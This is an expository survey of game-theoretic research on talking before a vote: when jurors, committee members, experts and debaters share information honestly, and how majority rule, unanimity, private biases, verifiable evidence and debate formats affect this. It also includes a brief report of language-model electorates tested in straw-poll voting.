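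Separate meetings let the committee also use some of the five's information. The five have no reason to lie to one another, and if all their signals are reassuring, they vote against a recall. The probability of danger is then below 1 per cent, even if the other three are voting to recall the drug. Those three would also oppose a recall if they knew the five's signals, so this veto helps everyone. It prevents about a third of the mistaken recalls and hardly ever keeps a dangerous drug on sale. Both types prefer separate meetings to the open poll, and the open poll to silence.

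Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, both types are at least as well off with either form of talk as with silent voting. They are more cautious about ranking separate meetings above open ones, because they consider only simple strategies for the open poll, and a more elaborate open discussion might do better.

Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv considered every possible way of organising the talk. They found that all voting rules allow the same set of outcomes, except for unanimity, which allows only some of them, and the rule that lets a single vote decide. The choice among the other rules may still matter, because Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out that the result relies on some members voting with everyone else for an alternative that the discussion has turned them against. One vote can't change a unanimous result under majority rule, so voting this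 way can be an equilibrium. Still, a member who voted for what she wanted would lose nothing and might gain if others did the same.

### When evidence has to fit together

In Coughlan's model, each juror's signal is only "guilty" or "innocent", so a juror who assumes that her answer is pivotal knows exactly how many guilty signals the others have. Deimen and colleagues show that people whose biases are known to differ can still report their signals honestly if those signals contain more detail.

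In their example, a guilty defendant committed the crime on either Monday or Wednesday, and a guilty signal names one of the days. An innocent defendant was either working or playing sport. Three guilty signals that name the same day are stronger evidence of guilt than three that don't. Two cautious jurors convict only if all three signals name the same day, while the third convicts on any three guilty signals. The jury decides by majority.

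Suppose the third juror has a "Monday" signal. If both others have "Wednesday", he could get the conviction he wants by claiming "Wednesday" too. But if both have "Monday", the same lie would prevent a conviction that all three want. His own signal makes the second case more likely, so he tells the truth. If his signal points to innocence, he has no reason to lie, because he too would acquit on only two guilty signals. Everyone is honest even though the jurors still disagree whenever all three signals point to guilt but name different days.

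With more jurors, they will be honest only if their biases are close enough that they agree in enough of the cases where an answer is pivotal. Coughlan's impossibility result therefore depends both on how simple the evidence is and on the conflict between jurors. Real trial evidence usually has many parts that can corroborate or contradict one another, which makes it harder for a juror to tell a lie that goes unnoticed and has the intended effect.

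### Polls before large elections

Han and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about straw polls. In their model, voters answer a poll, see the totals, and then hold a binding majority vote. Some voters always want one alternative, some always want the other, and the rest want whichever suits the true state. Neither group of committed voters is a majority. As the electorate grows, the vote almost always produces the decision a majority would choose if everyone knew the state. This holds in every approximate equilibrium, meaning one in which no group of voters could gain more than a negligible amount by coordinating to act differently.

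In one example, 20 people vote on epidemic rules. Five always support the rules, six always oppose them, and nine want them only if the risk is high. The risk is high with probability 0.6, and each signal is alarming with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. In a poll before the vote, the committed voters support their own side and the other nine report their signals. Since everyone knows how many committed voters are on each side, the nine can subtract those votes from the totals. If at least 11 people support the rules in the poll, at least six of the nine had alarming signals. High risk is then more likely than not, so all nine vote for the rules.

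Han and colleagues also tried the procedure on simulated electorates of 40 language models. The models played recruiters voting on whether to hire a candidate, and each had either a good or a bad impression of her. In one version, good impressions were more likely than bad ones even if she was unqualified. When the prompts for this version stated the probabilities exactly, electorates of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, made the right decision in 56 per cent of votes without a prior poll and 88 per cent of votes with one. Electorates of GPT-4o, an older model without such reasoning, were right about half the time with or without a poll.

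The theorem doesn't contradict Coughlan's. The committed voters' answers in the poll convey no information, just like those of the less cautious juror. The other voters may weigh mistakes differently, but they would all agree if they knew the state, and in a large electorate an honest poll almost reveals it. Suppose one voter acts if the probability is at least 50 per cent, another only if it is at least 99 per cent, and signals are right 60 per cent of the time. The two voters disagree half the time after pooling three signals, about 10 per cent of the time after 101, and almost never after 1,001. A jury of 12 has too few signals to reach such agreement reliably, and a large electorate would not get the same benefit if its members' signals shared a common error.

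## Talking before a vote when biases are private

Coughlan's jurors fail to pool their evidence because each knows how much evidence the others need to convict. Jurors who have just met seldom know this. Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that not knowing can make honest talk possible if the jury decides by majority, but not if it must be unanimous.

The only change to the three-person jury is that each juror now knows only her own type and thinks each of the others is cautious with probability q. A cautious juror still convicts only on three guilty signals, and a less cautious juror convicts on one or more. Guilt and innocence are equally likely, and each signal is right with probability p. The jurors answer a straw poll simultaneously, see the answers and then vote. A juror loses 1 if the verdict differs from the one she would choose if she knew all three signals, and loses nothing otherwise.

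### Honesty under majority rule

Suppose the other two jurors answer honestly. A less cautious juror with a guilty signal has no reason to hide it. If her signal points to innocence, she may be tempted to say "guilty", which would change a majority verdict in two situations.

| The other two jurors | Probability, given her innocent signal | Verdict if she says "innocent" | Verdict if she says "guilty" | Verdict she wants |
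|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cautious, both with guilty signals | q²p(1−p) | acquittal | conviction | conviction |
| both less cautious, both with innocent signals | (1−q)²((1−p)³+p³) | acquittal | conviction | acquittal |

If one of the other two jurors is cautious and the other is not, her answer in the poll doesn't affect the verdict. Two guilty signals are enough for her and the other less cautious juror to convict, whatever she says. If both signals point to innocence, she might persuade the other less cautious juror to convict by lying, but she and the cautious juror would outvote him.

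The lie helps her in the situation in the first row of the table and harms her equally in the second. She therefore tells the truth if the second is at least as likely, which means

((1−q)/q)² ≥ p(1−p)/((1−p)³+p³).

The right-hand side falls from 1 towards 0 as p rises from one half to 1. An innocent signal suggests that the others have innocent signals too, and this inference is stronger when signals are more accurate. She then has more reason to fear that a lie would convict someone when all three signals are innocent.

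A cautious juror with a guilty signal faces the opposite temptation. By saying "innocent", she can prevent a conviction she doesn't want if both of the others are less cautious and have innocent signals. But the same lie prevents a conviction she does want if both are cautious and have guilty signals. She tells the truth if

(q/(1−q))² ≥ p(1−p)/((1−p)³+p³).

Full revelation requires both conditions to hold. The cautious juror's condition always holds if q is at least one half, and the less cautious juror's always holds if q is at most one half, so only the less common type's condition can fail.

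When q is 0.6, the left-hand side of the less cautious juror's condition is 0.444. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.568. The condition fails and she lies, because a lie would help her in 7.6 per cent of cases and harm her in 5.9 per cent. If signals are right 80 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.308, and she tells the truth because a lie would help her in 5.8 per cent of cases and harm her in 8.3 per cent. She becomes honest at an accuracy of about 0.744. This threshold rises to 0.863 when q is 0.7 and to 0.988 when q is 0.9, so a juror who is almost sure that the others are more cautious than she is will be honest only if signals are almost always right.

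After an honest poll, voters can disagree only about how much evidence is enough to convict, and the verdict is the one a majority wants given all the evidence.

In the example, every unwanted verdict is equally bad. Austen-Smith and Feddersen report that a similar result holds if each extra guilty signal makes a juror more willing to convict, but the signals must then be more accurate.

The jurors must also answer at the same time. Suppose the less cautious juror speaks last and has heard two honest "guilty" answers. She knows that the others don't both have innocent signals, so a lie can no longer harm her, and she says "guilty" whatever her own signal. Van Weelden (2008), in *Deliberation Rules and Voting*, shows that when members speak in turn, they can communicate truthfully only if they would all agree in every state, whatever the voting rule. Real discussions are nearly always sequential,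 so the favourable result for majority rule applies better to written answers handed in before anyone speaks.

### Why a veto makes exaggeration safe

In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model, giving every member a veto makes members less candid. This contradicts a common defense of unanimity, which is that it forces a group to listen to everyone. They quote a South Australian court that made this argument about juries in 1993.

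When a jury must be unanimous to convict, the less cautious juror with an innocent signal can gain by claiming a guilty one, and the lie never harms her. If both of the other jurors have innocent signals, the lie might persuade them to convict, but she can then block the conviction by voting to acquit. If both have guilty signals and at least one of them is cautious, the lie brings about a conviction that she wants. This happens in 13 per cent of cases when q is 0.6 and p is 0.8.

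Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this happens far beyond the three-person jury. Their theorem covers committees of any size that keep the status quo unless everybody votes for a change. Members may have any finite number of possible biases and signals, but nobody is so partisan that no evidence could alter her vote. The theorem rests on three axioms:

- *Full support*: every combination of biases and signals has some chance of occurring.
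- *Consensus*: whatever biases the members have, some possible evidence would make all of them favour the change.
- *Monotonicity*: if one signal is stronger evidence for the change than another, it is stronger for every member, whoever holds it and whatever the others have seen.

Under these axioms, full revelation is possible with a unanimity rule if and only if members with different biases would always agree once they knew all the evidence.

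The proof starts from evidence that would convince everyone and weakens it one signal at a time. Suppose that weakening a single signal always made every member prefer the status quo. By monotonicity, they would also prefer it after any further weakening, so they would never disagree. If they can disagree at all, they must therefore disagree in some case where the evidence is one signal short of convincing everyone. If a member who wants the change holds the weak signal, she can get the change by claiming a stronger one. Exaggerating can't hurt her, because she can still vote against a change that she turns out not to want, so she exaggerates and full revelation fails.

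The mere possibility that members have different values can leave them with different beliefs about the facts. When q is 0.6, all three jurors have the same standard of proof 28 per cent of the time. In those cases they would agree on every verdict if they shared their evidence, but none of them knows that their standards match, and under unanimity they can't rely on one another's answers.

If members would never disagree, they can share everything under any voting rule, so whenever full revelation is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under every other rule. This matters beyond juries because the European Council decides unanimously on tax harmonisation, and members of the World Trade Organization typically need unanimous consent for trade agreements.

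Monotonicity excludes cases in which two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, including some of the sharpest conflicts of values. For example, a finding that a reform would weaken trade unions might make the reform more appealing to one legislator and less appealing to another. Austen-Smith and Feddersen argue that this restriction strengthens their negative result, since people should find it easier to share information when they all interpret it the same way.

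The theorem is convincing for evidence that simply accumulates, but its axiom also excludes evidence whose meaning depends on what the others have seen, and such evidence can make honesty easier. In the example from Deimen and colleagues, a signal that the defendant committed the crime on Monday is stronger evidence if the other signals also point to Monday, and weaker if they point to Wednesday. Those jurors can be honest under unanimity as well as under majority rule. If the least cautious juror reports "Wednesday" instead of "Monday" when the others both have "Monday", he loses a conviction that everyone wants. His veto can't restore it, because a veto can only block convictions.

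### Mistakes under the two rules

A committee may decide well even if its members are only partly honest. In the companion paper, *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen compare the mistakes committees make under the two rules. They use the committee of three in which each member gives weight λ to a private interest and 1 − λ to fairness. Each member's interest is equally likely to lie with x or y, and only she knows which. She may also have no signal.

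A committee can make two kinds of mistake. It makes an *error in common interest* if the combined evidence would persuade every member to favour one alternative but the committee chooses the other. It makes an *error in bias* if the combined evidence would leave each member favouring the alternative that suits her private interest but the committee chooses the one that suits only a minority.

Suppose λ is 0.2, signals are right 80 per cent of the time, and each member has a signal with probability 0.6. In a silent majority vote, members with a signal follow it and the others vote for their private interests. About 7 per cent of the time, two members without signals outvote the only member with one, which is an error in common interest. In another 3.5 per cent of cases, two members' signals conflict and the third member, who has no signal, decides the vote against the private interests of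 the other two, which is an error in bias.

Honest talk would prevent both. With these numbers, honest talk is an equilibrium under majority rule as long as λ is at most 0.22. The limit falls to 0.11 if each member has a signal with probability 0.2, and to 0.13 if the probability is 0.9.

A member is most tempted to lie when she has no signal and could invent one that supports her private interest. If the others have no signals either, or their signals conflict, her claim decides an evenly balanced debate in her favour. But if just one of the others has a signal, and it points against her interest, her claim may cancel evidence that would have changed her own mind. This risk keeps her honest, but it is small when nearly all members have signals or nearly none do.

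If full honesty isn't possible, members with signals may still report them while members without them argue for their private interests as though they had evidence. In the equilibria of this kind that Austen-Smith and Feddersen consider, talk under majority rule never causes an error in common interest that silent voting would have avoided. It can cause an error in bias, but only where a fully honest equilibrium also exists and the members don't play it.

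Under unanimity, x remains in place unless all three members vote for y. When the evidence can change the decision, full honesty is never an equilibrium. In one kind of equilibrium, members whose private interest favors y always argue for y and suppress any evidence for x. This is safe for them because they can still vote for x if the others' evidence changes their minds. Members whose interest favors x report what they know. Arguments for keeping x are therefore credible, but members can't distinguish an honest argument for y from one made by someone with an interest in y.

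This kind of talk can lead to worse decisions than a silent vote. In one of Austen-Smith and Feddersen's examples, λ is 0.1, signals are right 68 per cent of the time, and each member has a signal with probability 0.31. One member has a signal for y. The other two have no signal and a private interest in x, but would favour y if they knew of the first member's signal. In a silent vote, each reasons that her vote matters only if both others vote for y, in which case both might have evidence for it. They therefore vote for y, and the committee makes the right choice. After talking, each knows that at most one member has a signal for y, and that this member may be arguing out of private interest. This evidence is too weak to persuade them, so they veto y.

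Austen-Smith and Feddersen doubt that talking before a vote does more harm than good under unanimity rule. Majority rule does better in their comparison, but they compare only a few kinds of equilibrium, chosen partly to keep the analysis manageable.

### Expecting to be in the majority

The less cautious juror tells the truth when the others are probably like her in the cases where her answer matters. Adam Meirowitz found a related condition for groups in which some people may want opposite things. In the 2004 version of his paper *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation*, truthful talk is an equilibrium if and only if people of every possible type think it likely that a majority of the others share their type. In the published version (2007), the condition refers to a majority of the group instead.

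People of opposite types can both expect to be in the majority, even though only one type can be, partly because each person counts herself. In a group of three, she needs at least one of the other two to share her type. If each does so with probability 0.4, she is in the majority 64 per cent of the time. In a group of 101, she needs at least 50 of the other 100, which happens only about 3 per cent of the time with the same probability.

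Small groups therefore find it easier to be honest, while large ones have more information to share. Meirowitz concludes that in many reasonable cases the loss of honesty in a larger group outweighs the extra information, and that excluding some people at random would improve the group's decision. In the 2004 version of the paper, a large enough group almost always makes the choice that a fully informed majority would make, even without full honesty. In the 2007 version, this result fails in a natural equilibrium where people reveal only part of what they know.

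Odora (2025), in *Deliberation and Voting*, proves a stronger result for large electorates. In some states of the world, one candidate is the correct choice for everybody, while in others voters disagree because of their ideologies. Once the electorate is large enough, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule. An earlier version of the paper (Odora, 2021) points out that a large election therefore can't use truthful talk to identify both the correct candidate when there is one and the majority's favourite when there isn't.

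Odora's result rules out complete honesty, but a large electorate can still decide well without it. In Han and colleagues' model, large electorates almost always make the choice that an informed majority would make, even though the committed voters' answers to the poll convey no information.

### Whether the voting rule still matters

All these comparisons fix how people talk, usually as a single round of simultaneous messages. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, instead allow any number of rounds and both public and private messages. They show that, for any jury of at least three, all voting rules except those that require unanimity to convict or to acquit are then equivalent, meaning that they allow the same outcomes.

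In their example, each of four jurors has a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. Jurors 1 and 2 want to convict if guilt is at least 40 per cent likely, and jurors 3 and 4 if it is at least 60 per cent likely. Suppose two votes are enough to convict. In one equilibrium without talk, the first three jurors follow their signals and juror 4 always votes to acquit, so the jury convicts if at least two of the first three signals point to guilt.

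If conviction takes three votes, silent voting can't produce the same verdicts. Juror 4 would always have to vote to convict, and her vote would matter only when exactly two of the first three signals pointed to guilt. If her own signal then pointed to innocence, guilt would be 50 per cent likely, which isn't enough for her to vote to convict.

Talking before the vote solves this problem. The jurors report their signals to a neutral mediator, who tells everyone to convict if at least two of the first three jurors report guilty signals, and to acquit otherwise. The jurors all vote as the mediator recommends. Since they all vote the same way, no single juror can change the verdict, whether conviction takes two votes or three, so nobody gains by disobeying.

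The general proof uses the same method. If a jury can reach certain verdicts under one rule, a mediator can collect the same information under another rule and recommend a unanimous vote for the same verdicts. The voting rule then doesn't change how a juror's report affects the verdict, so it doesn't change her reason to be honest. Only a rule that requires unanimity lets one juror change the verdict by voting against the others.

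The jurors do not need a mediator. They announce their information publicly, and two of them also announce random numbers between 0 and 1. If the verdict has to be partly random, the jurors add these numbers and subtract 1 if the total exceeds 1. The result is a random number that neither of the two can influence alone. Gerardi and Yariv extend the equivalence to choices among more than two alternatives. With at least four voters, plurality voting, instant-runoff voting and several other common methods make the same outcomes possible once people can talk.

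The equivalence can require people to vote against what they want. Austen-Smith and Feddersen raise this objection, and Gerardi and Yariv accept that it matters when voters are partisan. They give the example of 12 jurors with no private information, nine who want to acquit and three who want to convict. Under every intermediate rule, either verdict is an equilibrium if all 12 vote for it. If each juror votes for the verdict she wants, the jury convicts when conviction takes three votes or fewer and acquits when it takes more.

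For other juries, they answer the objection with two assumptions. The other jurors' information could persuade each juror to favour either verdict, and her own information could sometimes change her mind. They show that jurors can then reach all the same outcomes without using a *weakly dominated* strategy, meaning one that never does better than some particular alternative and sometimes does worse. The assumptions are mild. With 12 jurors and signals that are right two thirds of the time, they hold for anyone whose standard of proof lies between about 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. American courts also question potential jurors before a trial to exclude those who couldn't consider the evidence fairly.

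Austen-Smith and Feddersen reply that this test applies to a whole plan before anyone has spoken. A plan can pass it and still require a juror to vote for a verdict she has come to oppose during the discussion. They think each vote should also make sense after the debate, and under that requirement the voting rule can matter again. Gerardi and Yariv discuss a similar requirement, that votes remain sensible even if others might vote by mistake, but say game theorists don't yet have the tools to apply it to every form of discussion.

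In the four-juror example, nobody votes against her own judgement when there is a mediator. Even if juror 4 has an innocent signal, she can infer from a recommendation to convict that at least two of the first three jurors reported guilty signals, which makes guilt 64 per cent likely. If the jurors instead announce their signals publicly, and only jurors 1 and 2 have guilty signals, everyone knows that guilt is 50 per cent likely. Jurors 3 and 4 then want to acquit, so if conviction takes three votes, the planned conviction requires at least one of them to vote against her own judgement.

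The objection is therefore strong when the discussion is open and weaker when a mediator controls what each person learns. Gerardi and Yariv note that different voting rules can lead to different results when the format of the discussion is fixed, as it usually is in a real committee.

### Declaring interests before speaking

Many organisations ask committee members to declare their interests before a discussion. Austen-Smith and Feddersen argue that this can prevent members from sharing all their information. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Majority Rules* (2007), Austen-Smith explained that a member who knows she is in the minority has no reason to share useful information, because it can only help the majority, but she does have a reason if she thinks she might be in the majority.

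In the three-person jury with majority rule, q at 0.6 and signals that are right 80 per cent of the time, everybody answers the poll honestly as long as biases are private. If the jurors declare their standards of proof first, they can still be honest when all three have the same standard, which happens 28 per cent of the time. In the other 72 per cent of cases, at least one of them has a reason to lie.

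But if signals are right only 70 per cent of the time, private biases don't produce full honesty. If members declared their biases, the 28 per cent of juries whose members share a standard could then pool everything they know. Under unanimity, too, declaring biases doesn't take away full honesty, and it can produce it in juries whose members turn out to agree. The case against declarations is therefore strongest for a committee that votes by majority, has good evidence and can't easily guess its members' views.

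The timing of the declaration also matters. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out in the companion paper that once all the evidence is public, members gain nothing from learning one another's biases. In an honest equilibrium, each member could therefore state her interest in the same message as her evidence without harm. A committee that wants both could ask members to write down their evidence and interests together, and circulate the statements only when everyone has finished.

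The argument also assumes that members can declare their biases credibly. An organisation can check whether somebody owns shares in a supplier, but a court can't check how sure a juror needs to be before she convicts. The argument doesn't apply to advisers who have no vote, because a minister who knows his engineer's bias can allow for it.

Even for voting committees, the effect of private biases on information sharing depends on the kind of evidence members have. In Deimen and colleagues' model, jurors can be honest even though everyone knows their biases. Mathis (2011) found that private biases prevent full sharing when members can prove what they know.

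## Evidence and arguments: when speech is more than cheap talk

Hard evidence, which speakers can withhold but not fake, can make even advisers with extreme biases useful. Including it in the model also reverses the finding that a unanimity rule discourages honesty.

### Why silence gives people away

Suppose a flood barrier needs 1, 2, 3 or 4 million, each equally likely, and the minister wants to spend exactly what it needs. A contractor wants him to spend as much as possible, and she has an authentic survey that shows the right figure. If she could only talk, she would always say 4 million, so the minister would ignore her and spend the average, 2.5 million.

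Now suppose she can show him the survey. If he still spent 2.5 whenever she showed nothing, she would show a survey that said 3 or 4 and hide one that said 1 or 2. Her silence would then mean 1 or 2, so he would respond to it by spending only 1.5, and she would do better to show a 2 as well. She now hides only a 1, so the minister can always work out the result, even though cheap talk from her would tell him nothing useful. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981.

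The unravelling argument requires the minister to know that she has a survey. Suppose she has one only half the time and can't prove it when she doesn't. She then shows a 3 or a 4 and hides a 1 or a 2. When she is silent, the chance that she has no survey is two in three, so the minister spends about 2.17 million. That is more than she would get by showing a 2, so the unravelling stops there. The minister must also know which way she is biased, because silence from somebody who wanted low spending would suggest a need of 4.

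In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts asked whether competition between interested parties could make up for a decision-maker's lack of suspicion. Suppose a credulous minister believes any survey he sees and spends 2.5 if he sees none. The contractor would hide a survey showing 1 or 2, but a taxpayers' group that had the same survey and wanted low spending would reveal it in exactly those cases. Whatever the barrier needs, one of the two prefers the true figure to 2.5, so the minister learns it without thinking about anybody's motives. Competition does not help if the parties have the same interests, because a second contractor would hide the same surveys.

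### Evidence and the unanimity rule

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theorem rules out full sharing of information under unanimity in any committee whose members might disagree once they had seen all the evidence. Mathis (2011), in *Deliberation with Evidence*, extended their model by letting members prove what they know, and found that unanimity then becomes the only voting rule that always allows full sharing. In this extended model, private biases prevent full sharing under fairly general conditions, although they can make people honest in cheap talk under majority rule.

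The cheap-talk proof depends on a less cautious juror claiming a guilty signal she doesn't have. If a guilty signal is a document, she can't produce one. She can keep quiet, but if everybody knows that each juror has a document, the others can infer from her silence that hers points to innocence. A cautious juror could hide a document that points to guilt, but she doesn't need to, because the veto that made exaggeration safe in the cheap-talk model also lets her block any conviction after she discloses it.

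This reasoning requires only that members can prove guilty signals. Consistent with this, Mathis (2006), in *Deliberation with Partially Verifiable Information*, found that unanimity does better than other rules when members can certify information that favours changing the status quo.

Under majority rule the cautious juror has no veto, so she may want to hide a document that points to guilt from two less cautious colleagues. If they knew she was cautious, they could treat her silence as a sign that the defendant is guilty. When biases are private, they can't tell whether a silent juror is cautious and hiding evidence of guilt, or less cautious and hiding evidence of innocence. Either assumption may give one type of juror a reason to keep quiet.

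Majority rule can still lead jurors to share all their information in particular cases. In the three-person jury where 60 per cent of jurors are cautious and signals are right 70 per cent of the time, cheap talk under majority rule fails because less cautious jurors invent guilty signals, which they can't do when signals are documents. If the jurors treat silence as a sign of innocence, the cautious ones also disclose, because hiding a document that points to guilt would more often prevent a conviction they want than one they don't. With evidence, this jury therefore shares everything under both rules, although only unanimity guarantees this in general.

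Wang (2021), in *Evidence and fully revealing deliberation with non-consequentialist jurors*, points out that Mathis's result depends on every member having evidence. Suppose signals are right 80 per cent of the time. One juror has a guilty document, another has an innocent one, and the third has nothing. Given both documents, the probability of guilt is 50 per cent. The juror with the innocent document would convict at 40 per cent, but the other two need 70 per cent, so they would acquit if they saw both documents. If she pretends to have nothing, they see only the guilty document, put the probability at 80 per cent and vote to convict. Under unanimity she takes no risk by hiding her document, because she can still vote to acquit.

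In Wang's model, members may lack evidence, and some care about how much evidence the jury has seen as well as which way it points. They might refuse to convict on a single document but convict on several that together imply the same probability of guilt. No voting rule then leads all members to share all their evidence. The proof assumes that members might have a wide range of biases, and that some might convict on one guilty signal however many others pointed to innocence. A real committee without such members might do better. But many committees include people who may or may not have seen relevant evidence, and Mathis's result applies poorly to them.

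Jackson and Tan (2013), in *Deliberation, disclosure of information, and voting*, study experts who advise voters and can conceal evidence but not lie. Here, too, unanimity can lead to more disclosure and a higher total payoff than majority rule. A small example shows how unanimity can increase disclosure. A project is equally likely to be good or bad, and an expert who wants it approved has a conclusive report half the time. Most voters will approve the project if it has at least a 30 per cent chance of being good, but one voter needs 60 per cent.

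If the expert shows good reports and hides bad ones, a project has a one in three chance of being good when she shows nothing. That chance is high enough for a majority to vote for the project, so under majority rule she doesn't need to show a report. Under unanimity she must show a good report to win the last vote, so half of all good projects fail because she has no report to show. Jackson and Tan find that the voting rule with the most disclosure does not always give the highest total payoff.

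### Proving part of a case

Debaters can seldom prove everything they say. Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi (1995) studied debaters who make claims and can present evidence to refute their opponents. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) summarises their finding that a little provability is enough for an equilibrium in which the listener believes one party unless somebody refutes that party's claim.

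For example, suppose the contractor has no survey and just names a figure. The taxpayers' group can prove that a false figure is false, but not what the true one is. The minister spends the amount the contractor names unless the group refutes it. If the group does, he assumes that the barrier needs only 1 million. The group would refute any inflated figure, so the contractor does best to tell the truth, and the group never has to produce its proof.

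In their own model, Glazer and Rubinstein ask how a listener should judge a debate when there isn't time to hear everything. Five facts bear on a choice between two outcomes. Each fact supports one outcome or the other, independently of the rest, and the right outcome is the one that at least three facts support. Two debaters know all five facts, and each always wants his own side to win. A debater can show a fact that supports him, but he can't fake one or show one that hurts him.

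The listener knows none of the facts and has time to see only two. He chooses a rule for deciding who wins, and he wants it to give the wrong result in as few of the 32 combinations of facts as possible.

| Format | Best rule, or one of the best | Wrong results out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater shows two facts | he wins if both are from facts 1, 2 and 3, or if they are facts 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Each debater shows one fact, simultaneously | debater 2 wins if his fact is next to debater 1's when the five are arranged in a circle | 5 |
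| Debater 1 shows a fact, then debater 2 replies with one | see the next table | 3 |

In a debate over five facts, a debater should win only if at least three support him. If he could win by showing any two supporting facts, he would win wrongly in all ten cases where exactly two support him. The best one-speaker rule accepts only four of the ten possible pairs, which leaves four wrong wins. Any three facts include at least one accepted pair, so he still wins whenever he should.

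The best format lets debater 2 reply, and the listener accepts only certain replies.

| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 wins if he replies with |
|---|---|
| fact 1 | fact 2 |
| fact 2 | fact 3 or 5 |
| fact 3 | fact 4 |
| fact 4 | fact 2 or 5 |
| fact 5 | fact 1 or 4 |

Debater 1 wins if he has a fact to which his opponent has no winning reply. For example, he can win with fact 1 if facts 1 and 2 both support him, or with fact 2 if facts 2, 3 and 5 all do. The wrong side wins in three of the 32 possible combinations. Debater 1 wins when he should lose if only facts 1 and 2 support him, or only facts 3 and 4, and he loses when he should win if only facts 1, 3 and 5 do.

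All five facts carry the same amount of information, yet fact 2 is a winning reply to fact 1 and fact 3 is not. Debater 2 knows that the listener is waiting for fact 2, so if he shows fact 3 instead, he in effect admits that fact 2 supports debater 1. The listener then knows of two facts for debater 1 and one for debater 2, and the probability that debater 1 is right is 75 per cent. If debater 2 replies with fact 2, the listener also takes into account that debater 1 had no better fact to open with, and the probability that debater 1 is right is 20 per cent. The listener therefore has no reason to depart from the rule after the debate.

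A ranking of the facts by strength can't replace the rule. Debater 1 wins if he shows fact 1 and his opponent replies with fact 3, but he also wins if he shows fact 3 and his opponent replies with fact 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such pairs. Five facts make ten pairs, so a rule without such pairs would need at least ten winning replies, one for each pair, but a rule with only three wrong results can have at most eight.

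Real audiences may judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it got worse in Bangkok. In the scenario, the student has equally good evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to mention only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 per cent. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of 62 students chose Brussels. A city's distance from the opponent's example doesn't affect the quality of the evidence, but somebody who answers Bangkok with Cairo makes the audience wonder whether education improved in Manila.

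Still, the rule people seem to follow is a bad one. If debater 2 must answer a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East, the listener reaches the wrong result in seven combinations. He would reach it in only four if he let just one debater speak and asked that debater for two cities from the same group. The model explains why a nearby example could be more persuasive, but it gives no reason to believe ordinary debates work well.

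Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a format that always leads to the right decision. Debater 1 names three facts that he says support him, without showing them, and debater 2 wins only if he can show that one of them doesn't, which requires just one proof. As in Lipman and Seppi's model, a claim that an opponent could refute can be more useful than a claim that comes with proof.

### Arguments as a way to discover one's own views

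A survey or a document proves the same thing to everyone who sees it, but moral arguments often don't. In *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, Hafer and Landa (2015) give the example of abortion, where one speaker argues that preserving human life outweighs any competing right, and another argues that women should have autonomy over their own bodies. Each argument convinces only listeners who already share its basic assumptions.

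In *Deliberation as Self-Discovery and Institutions for Political Speech*, Hafer and Landa (2007) call a reason *active* if a person already knows whether it convinces her, and *latent* if she will find out only when somebody makes the argument to her. They argue that listeners accept an argument because it follows from what they already believe, even though they hadn't noticed that it does. Listeners don't have to trust the speaker, so her bias doesn't affect whether an argument of this kind convinces them.

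In the 2015 model, policies range from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Each listener has an ideal policy, θ, but doesn't know what it is. On each question that might come up, she would side with the right with probability θ and with the left otherwise. If she starts out thinking every value of θ equally likely, and then finds that she sides with the right on r questions and with the left on l, her estimate of θ is

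(r + 1)/(r + l + 2).

A listener who sides with the right on two questions and with the left on one estimates her ideal policy at 0.6. If a right-wing speaker then convinces her on a new question, her estimate rises to 0.67. If he fails, she learns that she sides with the left on that question, and her estimate falls to 0.5. Her estimate stays at 0.6 on average, so a speaker who dislikes risk may prefer not to make his best argument.

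Hafer and Landa illustrate the consequences with a legislature choosing between tax rates of 18, 25 and 38 per cent. It votes first between 18 and 38, then between the winner and 25. At present a majority prefers 25 to either alternative, and 38 to 18. Nobody has yet made an argument about how a higher rate would affect private equity firms that are hostile to trade unions. Depending on how the members react to that argument, they could end up favouring 18 or 38.

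If the only debate is before the first vote, both the left-wing and right-wing speakers keep quiet, because each prefers a certain 25 to a gamble between 18 and 38. If they can also speak before the second vote, they no longer both keep quiet. By then the legislature can no longer choose 18, so the left-wing speaker can make the argument without risk. The right-wing speaker foresees this and makes it himself before the first vote, while 18 is still possible. If speakers can reopen the debate before each later vote, the general model always has an equilibrium in which they make every potentially relevant argument before the first vote.

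### An experiment on when speakers keep quiet

*Learning from Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa 2015) tested whether speakers weigh the risk of putting off the people they fail to persuade. An earlier version, *Rules of Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa 2008), describes an experiment with 165 subjects in ten sessions of 20 rounds each. In every round, the subjects formed groups of two speakers and one listener. The listener's ideal number was 0 or 10, with equal probability, and nobody knew which. One speaker wanted the listener to choose 0 and the other wanted 10. Each could make an argument for his number or send an empty message.

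If an argument was for the listener's true ideal, it "persuaded" her, meaning the computer told her the argument. Otherwise she learned only that a message had failed to match her ideal. She then chose a whole number from 0 to 10. Each person earned 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between her choice and that person's ideal.

In half of the treatments, the listener also learned which speaker had sent each message, so she could learn her ideal even from a failed argument. If the listener makes the best use of what she learns, a speaker can expect to earn the following numbers of tokens.

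| Can the listener learn from a failed argument? | Neither speaks | Only this speaker speaks | Only the opponent speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| no | 75 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 50 |

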